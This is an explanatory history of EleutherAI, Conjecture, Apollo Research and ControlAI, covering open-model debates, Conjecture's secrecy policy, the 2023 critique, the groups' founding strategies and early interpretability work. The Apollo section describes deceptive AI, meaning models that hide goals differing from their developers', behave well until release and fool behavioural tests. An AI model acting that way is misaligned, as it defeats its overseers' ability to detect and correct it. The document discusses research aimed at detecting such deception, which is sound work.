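# Apollo Research and ControlAI: two organisations that grew out of Conjecture

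## EleutherAI and Conjecture up to early 2023

Apollo Research and ControlAI work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Apollo Research studies AI models and tests them for deception. ControlAI campaigns for a legal ban on superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds human abilities across most domains. People from Conjecture, a London company, helped to found both in 2023. Conjecture had come out of EleutherAI, an online collective of volunteers who built language models and gave them away. EleutherAI and Conjecture both worried that AI would soon be powerful enough to do great harm and that nobody understood it well enough to prevent this. EleutherAI responded by working in public, while Conjecture kept its findings to itself unless it saw a reason to publish.

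### EleutherAI's case for open models

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that a network learns in training), but kept the model private. EleutherAI began that July, by its own account, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Stella Biderman, one of the group's lead researchers, later told the US Senate that the founders expected such models to be the future of the field and thought that withholding GPT-3 held back research on its capabilities, limitations and biases.

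EleutherAI had no formal membership and did not pay its participants. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and they did nearly all their work in channels that anyone could read. Donors supplied the computing power. Under the main deal, described in EleutherAI's *Year One* (2021), the cloud company CoreWeave would supply the processors for a model on the scale of GPT-3, EleutherAI would publish the weights, and neither would pay the other.

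On New Year's Day 2021 the volunteers published their paper on the Pile, a training set of more than 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. They released models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters later that year, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in early 2022. They also wrote a widely used toolkit for evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. But their largest model was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which matters for the argument they made about safety.

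EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* rests that argument on three claims. The first is that important safety research needs access to the model itself. Interpretability research, which explains what a neural network computes by examining its internal activations and weights, cannot be done through a commercial interface that returns only text, and some abilities appear only in large models. The second is that the first transformative AI might be a scaled-up version of the existing design, in which case researchers could start studying smaller versions immediately. The third is that models the size of GPT-3 seemed safe enough to release, since GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) acted on this reasoning in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. Besides the finished weights, they published a snapshot of the model from every 1,000 steps of its 150,000-step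 training run, so that others could study how it learned.

EleutherAI also held that OpenAI had done more than 99 per cent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that a simple recipe and enough money would suffice to build such a model. It thought secrecy could delay well-funded imitators by perhaps six months. It expected a very small share of dangerous actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought that withholding weights would not stop them. These proportions are guesses, and the argument seems to assume that the most dangerous actors are also capable ones. EleutherAI answered by pointing to itself, arguing that almost anyone could build such a model if unpaid volunteers could do so on borrowed machines.

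Finally, on disinformation, EleutherAI compared language models to "Photoshop for text" and argued that society needed to study the attacks and build defences, since troll farms and recommendation algorithms would keep doing damage with or without the models. These arguments reflected a distrust of companies, which EleutherAI thought had reasons to play down risks and discourage outsiders from looking for them. In *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy told VentureBeat that he wanted academics to have access, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

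EleutherAI's members defended openness for models that lagged behind the frontier, but the group wrote that it would not publish a model of unprecedented size, since no one could know what it might do. Phang and colleagues conceded that the group could consider its major releases carefully but could not scrutinise every remark in a public chat, and had to rely on participants' good sense.

### Conjecture's founding commitments

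Conjecture, founded by Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour, announced itself publicly on 8 April 2022 (Conjecture, 2022). Alfour had run a software firm that maintained the infrastructure of the Tezos cryptocurrency, and most of the other early staff came from EleutherAI. The company was set up to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, even when the systems become more capable than people. Investors put in about $10 million in 2022. They included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

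Conjecture expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive soon. It broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that neural networks keep gaining abilities as developers add parameters, data and computing power, and it thought the first AGI would likely use existing methods. These beliefs shaped much of its strategy. Conjecture thought it didn't have decades to build theory patiently, so it had to grow fast and study the kind of network already in use.

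Conjecture therefore planned to work on interpretability. The founders wanted methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters, and were less interested in tracing small circuits one by one. For example, they proposed to find and edit the places where a model stores a fact, and to train one model to label the inner parts of another. They planned to train their own models for this, both to compare versions of different sizes and because some properties might appear only in models near the state of the art, most of which were private. They promised not to push the frontier of capabilities themselves.

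Conjecture chose to raise money commercially. The day after the launch, adamShimi (2022) opened a question session, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, at which the researcher Ethan Perez asked why the company wanted products. He argued that charitable money seemed abundant, that products use up resources, and that profitable ones speed up the race between AI companies. Leahy answered that charitable funders attached more conditions than venture capitalists did, and had shown little interest in giving an unproven team the eight-digit sum it sought. A largely separate team would sell software subscriptions built on Conjecture's models, so that research would not lose people to sales. He wrote that the strategy would change if charitable funders offered $200 million a year for alignment work.

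The founders kept control of Conjecture to prevent investors from steering it. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the company's announcement, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, Leahy wrote that he held the only board seat and that the founders had a supermajority of the voting shares, which they intended to keep indefinitely. This protected the mission from shareholders but left outsiders with no check on the founders. When a reader asked how Conjecture would convince rivals that it was not racing them, Leahy acknowledged that he knew of no reliable way beyond stating its values and acting on them.

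Conjecture differed most sharply from EleutherAI in its secrecy. It adopted a policy it called "non-disclosure-by-default" out of concern for infohazards, meaning information that does harm by spreading. Leahy said that EleutherAI had struggled to contain such information because it worked so openly, that publication cannot be undone, and that serious alignment work is almost certain to find ways to make models more capable.

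Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), from July of that year, turned the principle into procedure. It covered only information that could advance AGI capabilities, but it read that category broadly: staff were not to reveal even that Conjecture was using an already published technique to train networks faster. Every project received one of three labels:

- Secret, for a written list of named people.
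- Private, for stated groups, such as the whole company or parts of the alignment community.
- Public, for anyone.

Conjecture staff could make a new project secret more or less on request. A private project could become public only if every member agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior leaders, would lose their job.

Conjecture justified walls inside the company with simple arithmetic. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, and people slip independently, then *n* people all keep it with probability *pⁿ*. For 30 people who are each 95 per cent reliable, that comes to 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. At 99 per cent reliability it is still only 74 per cent. The cost of the walls was a concentration of knowledge. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had access to every secret and private project, and he decided whether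 a leak had been deliberate. (If he fell under suspicion himself, Alfour would judge.)

Leahy did not regard this as a reversal. He thought the danger of large language models came mainly from people knowing that they were possible, so releasing the weights of a model behind the frontier revealed little, whereas publishing a new training trick might reveal a lot. This position is coherent but does not fully explain the change, because Conjecture also stopped releasing models by default and would consider exceptions only case by case.

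### The retrospective of November 2022

Eight months after it started, Conjecture (2022) published an unusually harsh review of itself. It judged its efforts by whether they had lowered the chance of catastrophe, and concluded that most had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

The interpretability team had spent much of its time on polysemanticity. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. The team proposed using polytopes instead, which are regions in the space of a network's activations where the network behaves like a single linear function, and found less mixing of meanings in them. Conjecture now judged the practical use of this work to be negligible, since it hadn't enabled anyone to do anything new with a network. The company judged its best-known conceptual work slightly more favourably. That work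 described GPT-like models as simulators that can play many characters rather than as agents with goals of their own. The idea was popular, but experienced researchers told the company that they had not found it helpful. Refine, Conjecture's incubator for independent researchers, had drawn people into the field but had not produced the radically different research agendas it was meant to.

Conjecture had published its secrecy policy partly so that others would copy it. Many had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar. *Orthogonal*, the launch text of a later alignment group, did call it "a sensible precedent". Fundraising had also gone badly. Senior staff had courted the established alignment funders at length and had spent months making research easier for them to understand, which slowed the research.

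Conjecture planned to run shorter experiments, publish rougher results sooner, and narrow its scattered projects to one agenda. It would also rely more on venture capital and products, and was setting up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, to sell the products. The change that looks largest in hindsight, though it took up only a few paragraphs, was in the founders' view of coordination, meaning agreement among AI developers and researchers on how to proceed. They had initially dismissed it as intractable, but now wrote that their opinion had "shifted a lot" and that they were working on it directly. They had found that other laboratories were more willing to cooperate than expected, and that many machine learning researchers had never heard a strong technical argument for alignment.

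### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture set out the single agenda three months later in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), dated 25 February. This was its new primary research direction, and the stated aim was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A system is boundable in this sense if people can tell in advance what it will and will not be able to do.

The proposal began with a complaint that developers train one big network end to end on a huge body of data, producing abilities that nobody designed or can trace. Conjecture called such systems "Magical" as a criticism. A cognitive emulation system would instead work through a problem in steps resembling those of a human reasoner. *Cognitive Emulation*, Conjecture's later explanation for general readers, says that a large language model reaches an answer by a logic unlike human thought, and that the user may never know if the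 answer is wrong. A cognitive emulation system would lay out its steps in readable language, so that the user could find the faulty step, edit it and run the process again. If asked to check a contract, for example, it would show which clauses it compared, against which rule, and what it inferred from each. A lawyer could then correct the rule without retraining anything.

This was meant to be safer than building ever larger models. To align an AGI directly, its makers must give a very capable and opaque mind the right goals, and they may not get a second try. To bound a system, they only need to know its limits and keep it within them. If it reasons in human-like steps, they have some basis for predicting what it can do and how it will fail. Conjecture claimed that bounded systems were a far simpler target and a useful step towards a full solution to alignment. The approach continued the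 company's interest in interpretability, but the aim was now to build systems that were understandable from the start, so that nobody would have to take them apart afterwards.

The proposal's main weakness was its lack of detail. Conjecture wrote that it would share little of the technical plan because most other developers were racing towards general and powerful AI. It therefore left open the central question of how to get human-like steps out of components that are themselves neural networks. A legible chain of reasoning offers little protection if the actual reasoning happens inside an illegible component. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Cognitive Emulation* complained that the post gave too little information to judge the proposal and passed over most of the points on which its viability depended. Another asked why Conjecture did not expect the approach to be competitive, and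 recalled that a rival project with a different technology had started sequencing the human genome years after the original project and finished at about the same time. The secrecy policy may have kept useful ideas from competitors, but it also prevented the people best placed to find flaws in the company's main idea from examining it fully.

### The critique of June 2023

In June 2023, anonymous writers published a long critique of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and its members staffed and funded much of AI safety. The critics had sent Conjecture a draft beforehand, and they published its reply in full.

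The critics thought that everything Conjecture had published, taken together, would not meet the bar for a workshop paper, because assumptions were unclear, confidence was too high and evidence looked cherry-picked. They attributed this partly to the leaders' limited research experience. They also found cognitive emulation extremely ambitious and impossible to assess while the plan stayed secret. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak and said it had already acknowledged this publicly. One reader, who said they had no stake in the company, thought the critics were applying the wrong standard, because Conjecture had been running sprints of about two weeks in search of a rare large success and had labelled the results as preliminary. Some of those results, the reader added, had changed what several independent researchers worked on, including early work on sparse autoencoders (small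 networks that break another network's activations into simpler features). The critics replied that $10 million and a staff of twenty was a lot to support on speculation alone.

Their most serious charges were about Leahy's trustworthiness. They reported complaints that he emphasised products to investors and safety to charitable funders, and that Conjecture overstated its standing in the field when it talked to governments. Because the sources were confidential, Conjecture could not answer the specifics and readers could not check them. The same sympathetic reader had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was direct with investors about his motives. Other criticisms drew on the public record. As an undergraduate in 2019, Leahy had claimed to replicate OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, but his version performed worse than the smallest GPT-2 model, and he later publicly admitted the error.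 He had also planned to release his model, then withheld it, then championed open release at EleutherAI, and then wrote one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field. The critics inferred that this policy might not survive commercial pressure, since Leahy could overturn it. That was a fair worry, given how completely the founders controlled the company.

The critics also held Leahy partly responsible for speeding up the AI race through EleutherAI. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's Discord server. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said in early 2023 that EleutherAI had in effect split into two, with his company working on capabilities and Conjecture on alignment. The critics concluded that EleutherAI had mostly failed at its safety aims, though they granted that its models had made some valuable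 safety research possible. If they were right on both points, the first claim in EleutherAI's case for release was sound but left out a drawback of open work, which also trains and gathers people who will go on to build more powerful systems.

The critics argued that Conjecture had grown to at least 22 people before it had a promising result, and that it had no clear plan for handling conflicts between profit and safety. Its first product, a transcription service called Verbalize, faced several established competitors. If a better product succeeded, larger companies could copy it with stronger models, and Conjecture would then have to train bigger models itself or pay a rival for access. The critics suggested a charter that would transfer voting power to an independent board once the company reached a certain value. They also said that Conjecture's staff took criticism defensively and had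 published nothing in peer-reviewed venues. They advised most people to work elsewhere, and funders to withhold funding until the company had dealt with these concerns.

Conjecture's leaders called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line, which left several points they could have answered unaddressed, including the one about corporate control. They objected that it attacked strategies they had already abandoned and drew on confidential talks with funders from August 2022. The critics denied this, saying that more than 90 per cent of the post rested on public information and their own impressions, but they softened its tone and made some of the advice more specific.

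The leaders spent more of their reply on strategy. They thought that a disagreement with the AI safety community around San Francisco was being presented as a judgement of character. Effective altruists had helped to fund and staff OpenAI and Anthropic, and the critics were recommending jobs at such companies over jobs at Conjecture. The leaders wrote that those companies were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it, and that anyone who cared about slowing the race should push for a ban on developing it. The critics answered that the faults of other laboratories did not excuse Conjecture's. Seven months earlier, Conjecture had only just stopped regarding coordination as hopeless.

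## How the two organisations were founded in 2023, and why they chose different work

Three researchers left Conjecture and, with five others, launched Apollo Research, also in London, at the end of May 2023 to test AI models for deception. Andrea Miotti, who had led policy at Conjecture, founded ControlAI the same year and was publishing under its name by October. Both groups feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Apollo wanted to help AI companies catch dangerous models before release, while ControlAI wanted governments to stop the companies from building such models.

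### Founders and early staff

Whether either organisation is an offshoot of Conjecture depends on which people and what work it took from there. Conjecture is itself a clear offshoot of EleutherAI, since the two shared two founders, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*. ControlAI comes close to that standard, and Apollo meets it only in part.

| Person | Role in the new organisation | Previous post |
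|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo: co-founder and chief executive | Epoch; doctoral student at Tübingen |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo: research and strategy lead | Conjecture, researcher |
| Dan Braun | Apollo: lead engineer | Conjecture, researcher |
| Beren Millidge | Apollo: founding member, soon left | Conjecture, researcher |
| Andrea Miotti | ControlAI: founder and chief executive | Conjecture, head of policy |
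| Gabriel Alfour | ControlAI: helped to found it | Conjecture, co-founder |
| Connor Leahy | ControlAI: adviser, US director from 2026 | Conjecture, co-founder and chief executive |
| Adam Shimi | ControlAI: policy researcher | Conjecture, early staff |

Hobbhahn, whom Apollo Research lists as a co-founder, came from outside Conjecture. He had worked at Epoch, a group that measures trends in AI such as growth in computing power, and had studied for a doctorate in machine learning at Tübingen. He was 27 when the British magazine Prospect interviewed him that autumn in a shared office in Whitechapel. He had grown up in Nuremberg and moved to Britain to work on AI safety. He said the organisation took its name mainly from Apollo as the god of truth and light, because interpretability is a bit like bringing light into a network.

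Sharkey, Braun and Millidge linked Apollo to Conjecture, where all three had worked on interpretability. In December 2022 they had published a joint interim report on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues (2023) expected their large starting team to work well partly because many of its members had worked together before. ("beren" is Millidge, who left on good terms for another opportunity.) The other four members were Chris Akin, who ran operations, and the researchers Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer.

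Apollo therefore took three of its first eight people from Conjecture, none of them a founder of that company. Its interpretability team can fairly be called an offshoot of Conjecture, but the word is misleading for Apollo as a whole. When Apollo advertised jobs later in 2023, Bushnaq and Braun were leading the interpretability work with advice from Sharkey, and two of those three had come from Conjecture. Balesni and Scheurer were leading the tests of model behaviour with advice from Hobbhahn, and none of them appears to have worked at Conjecture. Apollo also told applicants that it was not yet discussing its new interpretability method in public because of possible infohazards, a caution that anyone from Conjecture would have recognised.

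ControlAI had ties to Conjecture's leadership. In the October 2023 policy paper *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) gave his affiliation as "Control AI & Conjecture", so for a time he belonged to both. Conjecture had also been doing political work of its own, and in February 2024 it listed advising politicians among the activities of its first two years. Shimi, whom Conjecture had named among its early staff in 2022, later joined ControlAI's policy team.

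Accounts differ on who founded ControlAI. ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, a short biography on its website, calls him "the founder and CEO", and ControlAI's *About Us* lists no other founder. But ControlAI's *Gabriel Alfour* states that Alfour "helped Andrea Miotti found ControlAI". ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists Leahy as founder of EleutherAI and Conjecture, but only as US Executive Director at ControlAI. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* instead states that Leahy co-founded ControlAI in November 2023. This record is weak, since a language model checked it against a single source. Its date is also wrong, because Miotti was already writing for ControlAI in October and citing a poll under its name.

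According to the first-hand statements, which deserve more weight, Miotti founded ControlAI with Alfour's help. The ControlAI Podcast's *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy* is consistent with this, since it introduced Leahy as Conjecture's chief executive and Miotti as ControlAI's director. The distinction may have mattered little in practice, because Leahy was in effect a public voice for the same cause from the start. In later comments on an online forum, Miotti's examples of "us" speaking publicly about extinction included Leahy's appearances at the House of Lords and the Cambridge Union in autumn 2023. ControlAI can reasonably be called an offshoot of Conjecture, since its founder came from Conjecture's staff, one Conjecture co-founder helped him and another gave public support.

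### Apollo's argument from deception

Hobbhahn and colleagues used "deception" narrowly, to mean that a model appears to share its developers' goals but has different ones and conceals this from the people overseeing it. They argued that many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe involve deception of this kind. The launch announcement left most of the reasoning to a linked text. A deceptive model could behave well until its release, so its developers would miss the chance to catch the problem in testing and retrain or shelve the model.

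They also thought that detecting deception would help in many other ways. Researchers testing an alignment method need to know whether it worked or the model only learned to look better. Lawmakers and the public need concrete examples of failures, and a company about to release a model needs evidence about that particular model.

The claim that detection was tractable had the least support. Hobbhahn and colleagues called detection the most important and tractable step towards solving the problem, but when a LessWrong reader, M. Y. Zuo, asked them to explain why, nobody replied. They did have a plan, which was to break deception into the abilities it requires, test for each one, and then track how these abilities changed as models became more capable. Apollo's job advertisement named some of these abilities: situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances),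 stable preferences about more than the immediate future, and particular ways of generalising from training.

Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, asked whether Apollo wanted to learn if models can deceive or if they are inclined to, since a model might be able to deceive but never do it. Hobbhahn answered that Apollo would study both. It would first give a model a lot of help, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), to find out whether it had the components of deception, and then whether it could put them together. Next it would withdraw the help step by step to see if any deception remained. After that it would study which training methods make deception more likely, and use the results to keep companies from deploying deceptive models.

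Hobbhahn and colleagues expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually fool any behavioural test, so an auditor would need some access to a model's internals. But they thought interpretability was not yet good enough to use effectively on the most advanced models. They therefore started research on behavioural tests and interpretability separately, and meant to join the two later. Behavioural tests were usable in 2023 but would stop being reliable at some unknown point, and the plan depended on interpretability being ready by then.

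The interpretability team had two projects, a new unsupervised method and a continuation of earlier work on superposition. Early experiments looked promising, and the team planned to scale them up quickly and drop whatever failed. It also wanted to test interpretability tools themselves, for example by checking whether a tool can predict the effect of intervening on part of a network, find a hidden backdoor, or recover a known algorithm from the weights that encode it. Conjecture's polytope work had lacked this kind of check.

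Apollo also planned to work as an outside auditor for the companies trying to build AGI, telling them whether a model was, or could become, deceptive. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that, at best, auditing could turn alignment from a problem that people have to solve at the first attempt into one where they can try, fail and try again. They did not claim that it would make AGI safe. ARC Evals, an existing testing group now called METR, was already looking at a wide range of abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself or acquire resources. Apollo described its own approach as "narrow and deep" and thought that several somewhat independent teams would be better than one in any case.

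Apollo's founders addressed the worry that research on deception is itself dangerous, since a team looking for deception might create a deceptive model or publish instructions for making one. They argued that models were still too weak to do the harm they feared, so the information was worth the risk for the time being, and they promised to review that judgement regularly. They also planned to test mostly for the separate ingredients of deception, which they compared to showing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. The comparison is less reassuring than they intended, because Apollo also wrote that it would consider testing for complete deception in controlled settings if that seemed the best strategy.

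A reader of the announcement, posting as Orpheus16, asked what happens after a test for a dangerous ability comes back positive, a problem the research plan could not solve. Sharkey agreed that people had neglected the question. Another reader, Jordan Taylor, doubted that anyone could design a test for deception whose positive result would be convincing and still leave enough time to react. Apollo had only a partial answer. If it audited potentially dangerous models and found its own tools inadequate, it would say so publicly and argue against developing or deploying such models, but it could not force anyone to listen.

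### ControlAI's argument from scaling

Miotti wrote *Taking control* for the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He began with the danger of human extinction, and his evidence was mostly statements by prominent people. The heads of the three leading AI companies had signed a statement that year that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thought that people could lose control of AI within a few years. Miotti explained much less about how an AI system would cause extinction, so his case depends on these judgements. They carry some weight because several came from people with a commercial reason to say the opposite.

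He traced the danger to scaling, meaning building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. He argued that most useful AI work, such as detecting cancer, does not depend on scaling, so he could ask for a hard limit on a few companies while promising to leave nearly everyone else alone.

Much of the paper was an attack on responsible scaling policies. A responsible scaling policy is a company's own commitment to add safeguards when its models reach stated danger thresholds. Anthropic and ARC Evals had recently proposed such policies, and the summit's organisers had put "responsible capabilities scaling" on their list of topics. Miotti had five objections:

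- The policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side. A company may continue until a test shows that a model already has a dangerous ability, whereas in other high-risk industries a company must first show that its plans are safe.
- Nobody outside the company enforces them. It decides what risk is acceptable, and it may break its own policy if it thinks a less careful competitor is a greater danger.
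- The safeguards do not exist. Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know which ones it would need for AGI-like systems.
- A company need not say in advance what it will do when it finds a dangerous ability.
- The tests are inadequate. They would need a complete list of dangerous scenarios and abilities and a reliable test for each, and nobody has these.

The second objection is the strongest, because any voluntary promise has this flaw, however well worded. The fourth is too strong as a description of Anthropic, whose September 2023 policy included a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The fifth sets a very high standard. An incomplete set of tests will still catch some dangerous models, and Miotti's own plan would need people who could judge a company's evidence of safety.

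Under his plan, governments would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual calculations), which he put at around the size of ChatGPT. Companies building systems below that cap but above a lower threshold would first have to prove them safe. Work beyond the cap would go to a single, highly secure international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would study how to control powerful AI and could order an emergency halt. To show that the public would accept this, Miotti cited polls by the British firm YouGov in which 82 per cent preferred to slow AI development and 74 per cent wanted policy to prevent AI from reaching superhuman abilities. He took the figures from ControlAI and another group campaigning on AI policy, so the questions may have been chosen in a way that favoured these answers.

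Finally, Miotti thought governments had a brief opportunity to act because AI was impressive enough to alarm people but still too weak to cause extinction. Few companies could build the most advanced systems, and they needed expensive chips concentrated in a few places, which gave governments something they could control.

Apollo's founders also wanted companies to have to show that their models were not dangerous, and they made the same comparison with other regulated industries, naming medicine and aviation. They hoped to bring this about by demonstrating dangerous abilities in controlled settings, so that lawmakers and the public would see the problem for themselves. Miotti thought the public record already justified a law. The two sides disagreed more about imperfect tests. Apollo wanted to improve them and use them on the best models available, whereas Miotti thought companies would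 use them as permission to carry on.

### Why the founders chose auditing and advocacy

The simplest explanation is that people did what they were good at. Sharkey and Braun had spent the previous year on interpretability, Hobbhahn came from quantitative research on AI, and Miotti had been working on policy. Hobbhahn and colleagues nearly said this when they wrote that their team had strong backgrounds in technical alignment research and needed more engineers and hands-on researchers, since it was not mainly short of concepts.

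Skills explain Apollo's choice better than ControlAI's. Alfour had a background in theoretical computer science and had designed a programming language before he ran companies, and Leahy had built language models. Both could have put all their effort into technical work, and Conjecture was still doing some. Miotti later wrote that staff with no insider networks and at most a few years in policy had started all of ControlAI's efforts with lawmakers, and he attributed the results to a method that new recruits could learn. He was answering doubts about whether ControlAI could grow, so he had a reason to stress the method over the people. But if he is even roughly right, unusually good connections were not why the founders chose advocacy.

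Apollo's funding is better documented than ControlAI's. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records that Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety, awarded Apollo $1,535,480 in June 2023 for research on evaluating whether models are aligned and safe, with a focus on interpretability and deception. A few days earlier, Hobbhahn and colleagues had estimated their first-year shortfall at $1.4 million. If the grant came on top of the starter funding they already had, it covered the shortfall with about $135,000 to spare. They had hoped for far more, and in early June they raised their estimate of what they could usefully spend from $4–6 million to $7–10 million.

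Apollo's plan was public before this grant was awarded, which suggests that Apollo did not choose its subject to suit the grant. Talks with the grantmaker could have shaped the plan earlier, but nobody involved has described any. The founders said they would rather have money from philanthropists or governments than from customers, because an auditor that maximises profit has bad incentives. They considered becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also binds it to a stated public purpose), but only if donations fell short and they found a product that improved safety. Apollo eventually became a company, but at first it operated under Rethink Priorities, a research charity that handled its money and gave it charitable status in the United States.

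ControlAI's early funders are harder to identify. *About Us* gives the organisation's legal forms but names no donors. ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in Britain, a usual form for a non-profit there, and a 501(c)(4) organisation in the United States, a tax category that allows much more lobbying than a charity may do. Both forms suit a campaign, but ControlAI presumably chose them because it had already decided to campaign. Its founders may also not have expected the kind of support that Apollo received, since Conjecture had failed to win over the established alignment funders and its leaders had quarrelled publicly with effective altruists in June. This is an inference, and no founder of ControlAI has given it as a reason for campaigning.

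The two groups also differed in what they needed from the AI companies. Apollo said openly that it needed access to advanced models to audit them, and it expected to need access to their internals, which companies guard closely. In the shorter announcement on its website, Apollo Research (2023) wrote that it was working on ways to reduce the risk of intellectual property theft so that companies could cooperate. An organisation that asked governments to end those companies' main line of work could hardly have asked for the same cooperation. ControlAI needed nothing from the companies and could treat them as opponents. Miotti opened his discussion of responsible scaling policies with a quotation from the physicist Max Tegmark, who compared the phrase to "clean coal".

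ControlAI's freedom may have been a result of avoiding technical work rather than the reason for it, and Miotti did not give it as a reason in 2023. Apollo needed the companies' cooperation, but it could still ask for laws that restricted them without closing them. Before the summit, Hobbhahn told Prospect that he would argue there for strong, technically informed regulation that changed the companies' incentives. But an auditor that depends on access always has a reason to hold back some demands, and Apollo's promise to speak out if its tools failed would be hardest to keep when a company could shut it out.

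The summit explains some of the difference, mainly on ControlAI's side. Apollo launched in the last days of May, about a week before the British government announced the summit, so the summit cannot have drawn Apollo's founders into auditing. Miotti called it a "historic opportunity" and set out in advance how to judge it. An insufficient summit would endorse voluntary measures. An adequate one would acknowledge the extinction risk and agree in principle to limit scaling, and an excellent one would agree on concrete limits and commit to ending the race to AGI. It is not clear whether the summit prompted Miotti to found ControlAI or gave a new organisation its first target. Hobbhahn was also hopeful about the summit, and said it would be "a really big disaster" if everyone shook hands and went home.

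The two organisations seem to have chosen different work mainly because they disagreed about whether technical work could succeed while the race went on. Apollo's founders thought there was still time to learn. They considered the models of 2023 too weak to do the harm they feared, and hoped that good detection would let companies find a deceptive model, hold it back and try again. Miotti thought that dangerous systems might be two to five years away and that no company had the safeguards to control them. He still wanted the research, and MAGIC would have employed scientists to do much the same work as Apollo, including developing new tests. But he wanted governments to halt the race first, so that the scientists would not have to keep pace with it.

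Miotti has since stated this more firmly. In forum comments he called a worldwide ban on superintelligence the precondition for any plan to build it safely, and agreed with an older essay whose author held that only a strong public movement pushing governments to regulate could solve the problem. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, describes informing governments and the public as the most natural and promising approach. These statements come from years after the founding, when ControlAI had a strategy to defend and donors to persuade, so they are weaker evidence of what anyone thought in 2023. They are, however, consistent with *Taking control* and with the change of mind about coordination that Conjecture's founders announced in their November 2022 review. In the same review, the founders said they had found little use in their company's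 interpretability results. Sharkey and Braun, who had worked on those results, left Conjecture to continue with interpretability.

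## Apollo's research into the insides of neural networks, 2022 to 2025

At Apollo, Sharkey and Braun continued to work on a problem they had studied at Conjecture, which was how to divide a neural network into parts small enough to understand. Researchers need such parts to explain what a network computes, but the obvious ones, such as neurons and layers, rarely match the separate things the network has learned. From 2022 to 2025, overlapping groups of researchers tried regions of a network's activation space as the parts, then directions in that space, and finally pieces of the weights. At the start of 2025, their newest method still worked only on toy networks, so the tool for finding deception that Apollo had hoped for in 2023 was some way off.

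### The polytope lens

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. By 2022 many researchers pictured a feature (a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog's nose) as a direction in this space. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

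In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues looked for where this picture fails. Eleven people at Conjecture wrote the paper, including Braun, Millidge, Alfour and Leahy. They took InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and multiplied all the activations in one hidden layer by a constant. This did not change the direction of the activation vector, so a linear network would have given the same answer. InceptionV1 instead started to classify a cougar as a cheetah, which showed that the meaning of a direction also depended on the size of the activation.

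The cause is the nonlinear step inside each layer, commonly a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the ReLU, so a flat boundary separates the inputs that turn it on from those that leave it off. For two neurons that share two inputs, these boundaries are lines that divide a plane into up to four regions. Within each region no neuron switches on or off, so the layer acts as a single linear map plus a constant. The regions are polytopes, which generalise polygons to any number of dimensions. Black and colleagues labelled each one with a string of ones and zeros showing which neurons were on.

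If the labels of two polytopes differ in one digit, the polytopes differ in the state of one neuron, so they usually transform their inputs in similar ways. The team proposed that a feature is a group of such neighbouring polytopes, and tested three predictions.

They expected small regions to have a single meaning even where a direction had several. When they grouped nearby activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT2-small, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, most groups had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. This worked even when they grouped only the labels. But directions they extracted with a standard statistical method also mostly had single meanings, which weakened the case for replacing directions with regions.

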